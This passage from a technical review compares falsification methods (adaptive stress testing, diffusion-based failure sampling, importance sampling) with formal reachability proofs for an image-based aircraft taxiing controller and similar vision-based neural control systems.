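The published means and log-likelihoods are precise enough to work out which disturbances these failures contain. With three values, the sequence has 30 disturbances at full strength and five steps with none. With four values, it has 29 at full strength and six weak ones, and with six values at least 30 at full strength. All three therefore need more full-strength disturbances than the 21-step failure, plus extra steps. Under *p*(*a*) as defined, however, the failure with six values scores −37.7, higher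 than the 21-step failure's −51.2, because its weaker disturbances raise its score. The conclusion that tree search missed a better failure in that experiment assumes the learner's reward used the same scale as the published scores.

Julian and colleagues attribute the longer failures to the many weak disturbances that tree search also has to consider. Lee and colleagues note that their version of tree search is certain to find the best sequence only as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and these searches ran for a few hours.

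Deep Q-learning did better than tree search with six values and worse with two or four. Its best score, −166.7, is below −147.9. The comparison isn't entirely fair because deep Q-learning trained on random starting positions, while tree search always started near the centerline.

### Likely sizes and unlikely patterns

A larger problem with "most likely" is that *p*(*a*) does not depend on the pattern of a disturbance, while Marabou always searches for the most harmful pattern. Real noise would almost never produce that pattern. If noise changed each pixel by a coin flip, as in the earlier example, the chance that it had even half the effect of the worst pattern would be less than one in a hundred million per image. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the chance that a random disturbance is harmful falls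 exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

The log-likelihood is therefore better understood as a measure of how little an adversary would have to change the images, if the adversary always knew the worst pattern. It is useful for comparing two versions of a controller, but it doesn't show how often an aircraft with an ordinary camera would leave the runway.

### The same failure again and again

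Even with a realistic disturbance model, finding one likely failure reveals little about the others. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the range of failures AST finds. One of their test systems was a simulated lunar lander that fails in about one of every two million ordinary runs. They collected 1,000 of these failures by random simulation, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. AST made the lander fail in 91 percent of its runs, but only 3 percent of the collected failures had a close match among those runs.

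Delecki and colleagues propose a different method that uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In each round, the model generates sequences of disturbances, and the algorithm retrains it on the ones that brought the system closest to failure. The lander failed in 67 percent of runs, less often than with AST, but the runs matched 88 percent of the collected failures.

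*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) describes a trial of both methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows with distance. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution as an upper limit on the errors that an acceptable sensor may make, rather than fitting it to a real sensor, so that the failures would be informative about any sensor that meets the requirement.

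| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 | |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both methods deliberately choose harmful noise, so neither 94.6 nor 3.1 percent is the truck's failure rate. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which suggests a rate below about 0.15 percent under this noise model. AST cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion model, but its collisions all followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and had a higher average log-probability. Warner and colleagues add up log-probabilities only until the collision, so differences in run length may account for part of the log-probability gap, as they do for the taxiing failures.

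AST's results also depended heavily on its settings. When Warner and colleagues varied one setting at a time, the average log-probability ranged from −1,186 to −7,513. The results would not vary this much if AST reliably found the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues also found that AST first shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right, although only a shift to the left was needed to cause a collision. The taxiing aircraft's first turn to the right looks similar, but it served a purpose, because a constant push to the left at 0.035 was not enough to cause a failure.

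The taxiing experiments may also have missed some kinds of failure. Nearly all of the detailed analysis concerns one sequence of 21 disturbances, and the controller could have other weaknesses unrelated to the gaps in the centerline.

Estimating the failure rate requires a different method. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to choose disturbances that often cause failures. They correct for this bias by weighting each run by the probability density of its disturbances under the original model, divided by their density under the trained network. Both densities have the same unit and cover the same number of steps, so the unit cancels for runs of any length. On four test systems that fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs, the average estimate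 was within 6 percent of the true rate. Applying this method to the taxiing controller would require a model of how likely each pattern of pixel changes is, as well as how likely each size is.

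## What falsification and formal verification each establish

In their 2019 work on collision avoidance, Julian and Kochenderfer argued that simulation cannot guarantee safety because it tests only a finite number of encounters. A year later, Julian and colleagues tested the taxiing controller in a simulator and wrote that verifying that real-world image-based systems never fail is "intractable or impossible". The two positions are consistent because the 2019 proofs depend on conditions that a camera doesn't meet.

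### Proofs for networks with three inputs

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states of an encounter between two aircraft into small boxes, or cells. For the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, each cell covers a narrow range of altitude differences, a narrow range of vertical speeds and one second of the countdown until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The proof works as follows:

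1. Start with all cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each of these cells, use a verifier to find all the advice that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
3. Compute where each piece of advice could take the aircraft within one second, and collect all cells that this region touches.
4. Repeat from these new cells until one of them contains a near miss or the set of cells stops changing.

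The method always rounds outward, so the cells contain every state that the modeled aircraft can reach and some that it can't. If no cell contains a near miss, the modeled aircraft can't have one. If a cell does contain one, the modeled aircraft may be able to reach it, or the rounding may have added it.

The proof used 653,600 cells and took 52.5 million verifier queries and about five and a half hours of processor time. It guaranteed at least 390 feet of vertical separation at the end of the countdown, well above the 100 feet below which an encounter counts as a near miss. The guarantee assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot follows the advice at close to a set acceleration. The proof still worked when that acceleration could differ from the set value by 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². It also failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond, until Julian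 and Kochenderfer added a rule against repeatedly reversing the advice.

Their second system advises pilots to turn left or right. When they allowed for errors of up to 5 percent in the measured distance to the other aircraft, the verifier took about a hundred times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. Such errors are the main concern for a controller that steers by camera.

Each additional input also multiplies the number of cells. Splitting the range of each of the taxiing network's 128 input pixels in two would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. Without a description of the images the camera might produce, there isn't even a precise statement to prove.

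The stress test produces many small proofs, one for each UNSAT answer from Marabou. But the search visits only some states, so the 2019 argument against simulation also applies to the stress test.

### A proof with generated images

Katz and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, replied in 2021 with a proof for the same network. They objected that the stress test gives no guarantee and covers only pixel noise, not changes to the scene such as different lighting or skid marks.

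To get a precise statement to prove, they replaced the camera with a surrogate, a learned model that produces images from the aircraft's state. Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from the training images, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-meter stretch of the runway, taken up to 11 meters from the centerline and at angles of up to 30° to it.

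The generator takes four numbers: the crosstrack position, the heading angle and two latent variables that account for differences between images taken at the same position and angle. On this runway, the main difference is how much of a centerline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller generator that a verifier could handle. Their first attempt produced only images of the gaps between dashes, so they trained another to copy the large generator's output directly.

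Katz and colleagues fed the generator's images directly into the controller's network. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128, which makes the method from the collision avoidance proofs practical. They divided the positions and angles into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command, for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. They excluded more extreme values because the generator often produced flawed images from them.

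With these bounds they tested two properties. To check whether the aircraft could leave the runway, they marked all cells more than 10 m from the centerline as failures, then marked every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. The unmarked cells are safe, and they include every position on the runway, provided the aircraft points roughly along it. In most of the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outward, so it probably has no time to turn back.

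For the second property, they started from all positions on the runway and all angles below 10° and followed the reachable cells forward in time. After 16 seconds, these cells had shrunk to a small region around the centerline and then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there indefinitely. The 400 ordinary runs had suggested similar behavior, but this result covers every starting state in the range.

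A cell without a proof may still be safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) applied a version of this method to the same system at different control rates. It proved 90 percent of the cells safe when the controller steered once a second, 76 percent at ten times a second and none at a hundred times a second. Steering more often normally improves control, but it also adds steps to the proof, and rounding errors accumulate with each step.

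Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced two sources of this error. Within a cell, an aircraft further from the centerline usually gets a stronger correction. The earlier method stores only the range of positions and the range of steering angles, so it must also allow for the furthest aircraft getting the weakest correction. Cai and colleagues kept track of the correction for each state. They also combined several control steps into one large network, which let them round to whole cells less often. On the taxiing task, the earlier method's final region was 2.75 times as large as theirs.

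### Why the proof and the failures are compatible

The aircraft left the runway in the stress test, while the proof shows that it stays on. Both results can be correct because they concern different images. The proof covers images from a generator trained on undisturbed images, and nothing in that training would lead it to produce the patterns that Marabou found for the stress test.

An image can evidently be close to what the generator produces, by the usual measures, and still not be covered by the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports a root mean square error of 0.041 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the generator's images and X-Plane's. The smallest disturbance that caused a failure in the stress test changed no pixel by more than 0.028. The comparison is rough, because Akinwande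 and colleagues fixed the latent variables at their middle values, and other values would have matched some images better. Also, the generator's errors aren't chosen to make the network fail, as the stress test's disturbances are.

The two results are consistent. In the proof, the latent variables can change freely at every step, so the proof covers an aircraft crossing the centerline in a gap between dashes. Without noise, the gaps alone don't take the aircraft off the runway, and the disturbances that Julian and colleagues replayed from other starting points caused failures only in the gaps. The danger therefore seems to come from the combination of gaps and noise, which neither the proof nor the ordinary runs covered.

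The proof also uses the two simplified equations of motion, while X-Plane simulates the aircraft's motion in much more detail. The steering laws differ too, so the proof would not transfer directly to the simulated Cessna even if the images were identical.

The proof only partly resolves the second objection to the stress test, about lighting and skid marks. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work, and their latent variables mainly describe the dashes. To measure coverage, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. This can show that the generator missed part of its training data, but it can't detect a condition that was absent from the data.

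### Searches over realistic conditions

Searches can cover lighting and weather without a surrogate because the simulator can render both. Fremont and colleagues did this for Boeing's much larger TaxiNet. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle, and ran each simulation for 30 seconds. To pass, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

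Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in about 4,000 random runs. It passed 55.2 percent of them and left the runway in 9.1 percent. These figures estimate failure rates, which the stress test can't do, but they apply only to the mix of conditions the team chose. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always passed, so the network's errors caused the failures.

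Fremont and colleagues traced two of the causes. TaxiNet veered off completely about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the painted lines. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in X-Plane. A tire mark on the runway had a negligible effect.

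They then retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original:

| Training images | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues consider such failures more meaningful than pixel-level ones because they could easily occur in reality. This criticism of the stress test's disturbances is fair, although the weakness in the gaps between dashes also has an ordinary physical cause.

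Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched more systematically. They tested a convolutional network that takes the full 360-by-200-pixel color image as input, using the same runway and steering law as Katz and colleagues. They rendered an image at each point on a grid of about a million positions and angles, recorded the controller's responses, and used them to compute which starting states lead off the runway. This took 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every grid point. The method uses mathematics from formal verification, but it does not guarantee anything about states between the grid points.

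One group of failures began on the right side of the runway. The network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered the aircraft toward it and off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a pavement-colored patch, the aircraft completed the run. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, but the aircraft left the runway from other starting points, where the centerline was hard to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

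They also found more unsafe starting states to the right of the centerline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures less of the runway when the aircraft is on the right. Julian and colleagues had suggested studying a second camera on the left wing, and this result is a reason to do so.

### Falsifying first, then proving

A proof based on a surrogate covers only the images the surrogate can produce, so a better surrogate makes the proof more informative. The surrogate must also be simple enough for a verifier to analyze. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent variables make proofs harder without adding much. The variables have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which range matches real conditions, and a wide range includes images that no camera would produce. Their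 surrogate omits latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state. This gives tighter bounds, but the proof covers no variation in the scene.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning where they can. In their color braking task, for example, the variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so a proof over that range covers a definite set of conditions. For taxiing, their surrogate had an error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the GAN, which had about the same number of parameters. A version with less than a quarter of the parameters had an error of 0.037. They tested only image quality for taxiing and did not attempt a new safety proof.

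Their new proofs concern an emergency braking task, in which a car must stop before hitting an obstacle. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and first try to make the car fail, with 5,000 random samples in each cell. A cell with a confirmed collision needs no proof attempt. For the others, they compute the states the car can reach, splitting cells where the bounds are too loose. If the result is still inconclusive, they work backward from a collision to show that the car can't get there from the states it has reached.

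| Camera surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Falsified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color, with sun height | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, so the difference between them comes from the proof method. All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open turned out to be safe. The backward step produced most of the proofs (3,774 of 6,536). In the color version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and they had replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify. Larger networks remain difficult, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still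 describes neural network verification as an open problem.

The number of falsified cells is a poor measure of the braking controller's quality. The task's equations limit the car's braking to 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. A rough calculation shows that no controller could prevent a collision in about 32 percent of the starting states, so most of the 3,464 falsified cells are unavoidable failures.

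Falsification and proof worked well together, settling every cell, but the results apply only to the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their surrogates on simulated images, and they point out that no formal guarantee connects a surrogate to the camera it replaces. A low average error doesn't provide one, because a single unusual image could still produce a large steering error. The collisions they found also occurred with generated images, whereas the taxiing failures occurred with images that X-Plane rendered and Marabou disturbed.

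### Pixel noise and scene variation together

Katz and colleagues left the combination of scene variation and pixel noise to future work, and nobody appears to have since published a proof that covers both for the taxiing controller. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents closed-loop proofs that allow for geometric changes to objects in the scene instead of limited pixel changes. *SAVER* describes a taxiing test in which random noise changed each pixel of the simulator's images, but the test was statistical. The aircraft started 5 m from the centerline and had to be within 1 m of it after another 100 m of runway, with a probability of at least 90 percent. After 381 runs, the test did not confirm this, and the limit had to rise to about 1.9 m to reach 90 percent.

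A combined proof would add a disturbance to the generator's output. With *g* for the generator and *z* for its latent variables, the controller would receive

*x* = *g*(*d*, *θ*, *z*) + *a*, with |*aᵢ*| ≤ δ for every pixel *i*.

This adds 128 unknowns, but the proof would not have to divide them into cells. For each cell of positions and angles, the verifier would search for the most extreme steering angles over all allowed values of *z* and *a*. These bounds would widen as δ grows, and the proof would fail once δ is large enough.

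The largest noise bound δ for which the proof succeeds would be a lower limit on the noise the controller can tolerate in the model. Any failure a search finds gives an upper limit, because it shows that the controller can't tolerate noise of that size. For the taxiing controller, the search in X-Plane gave an upper limit of 0.028, but nobody has yet proved a lower limit above zero.
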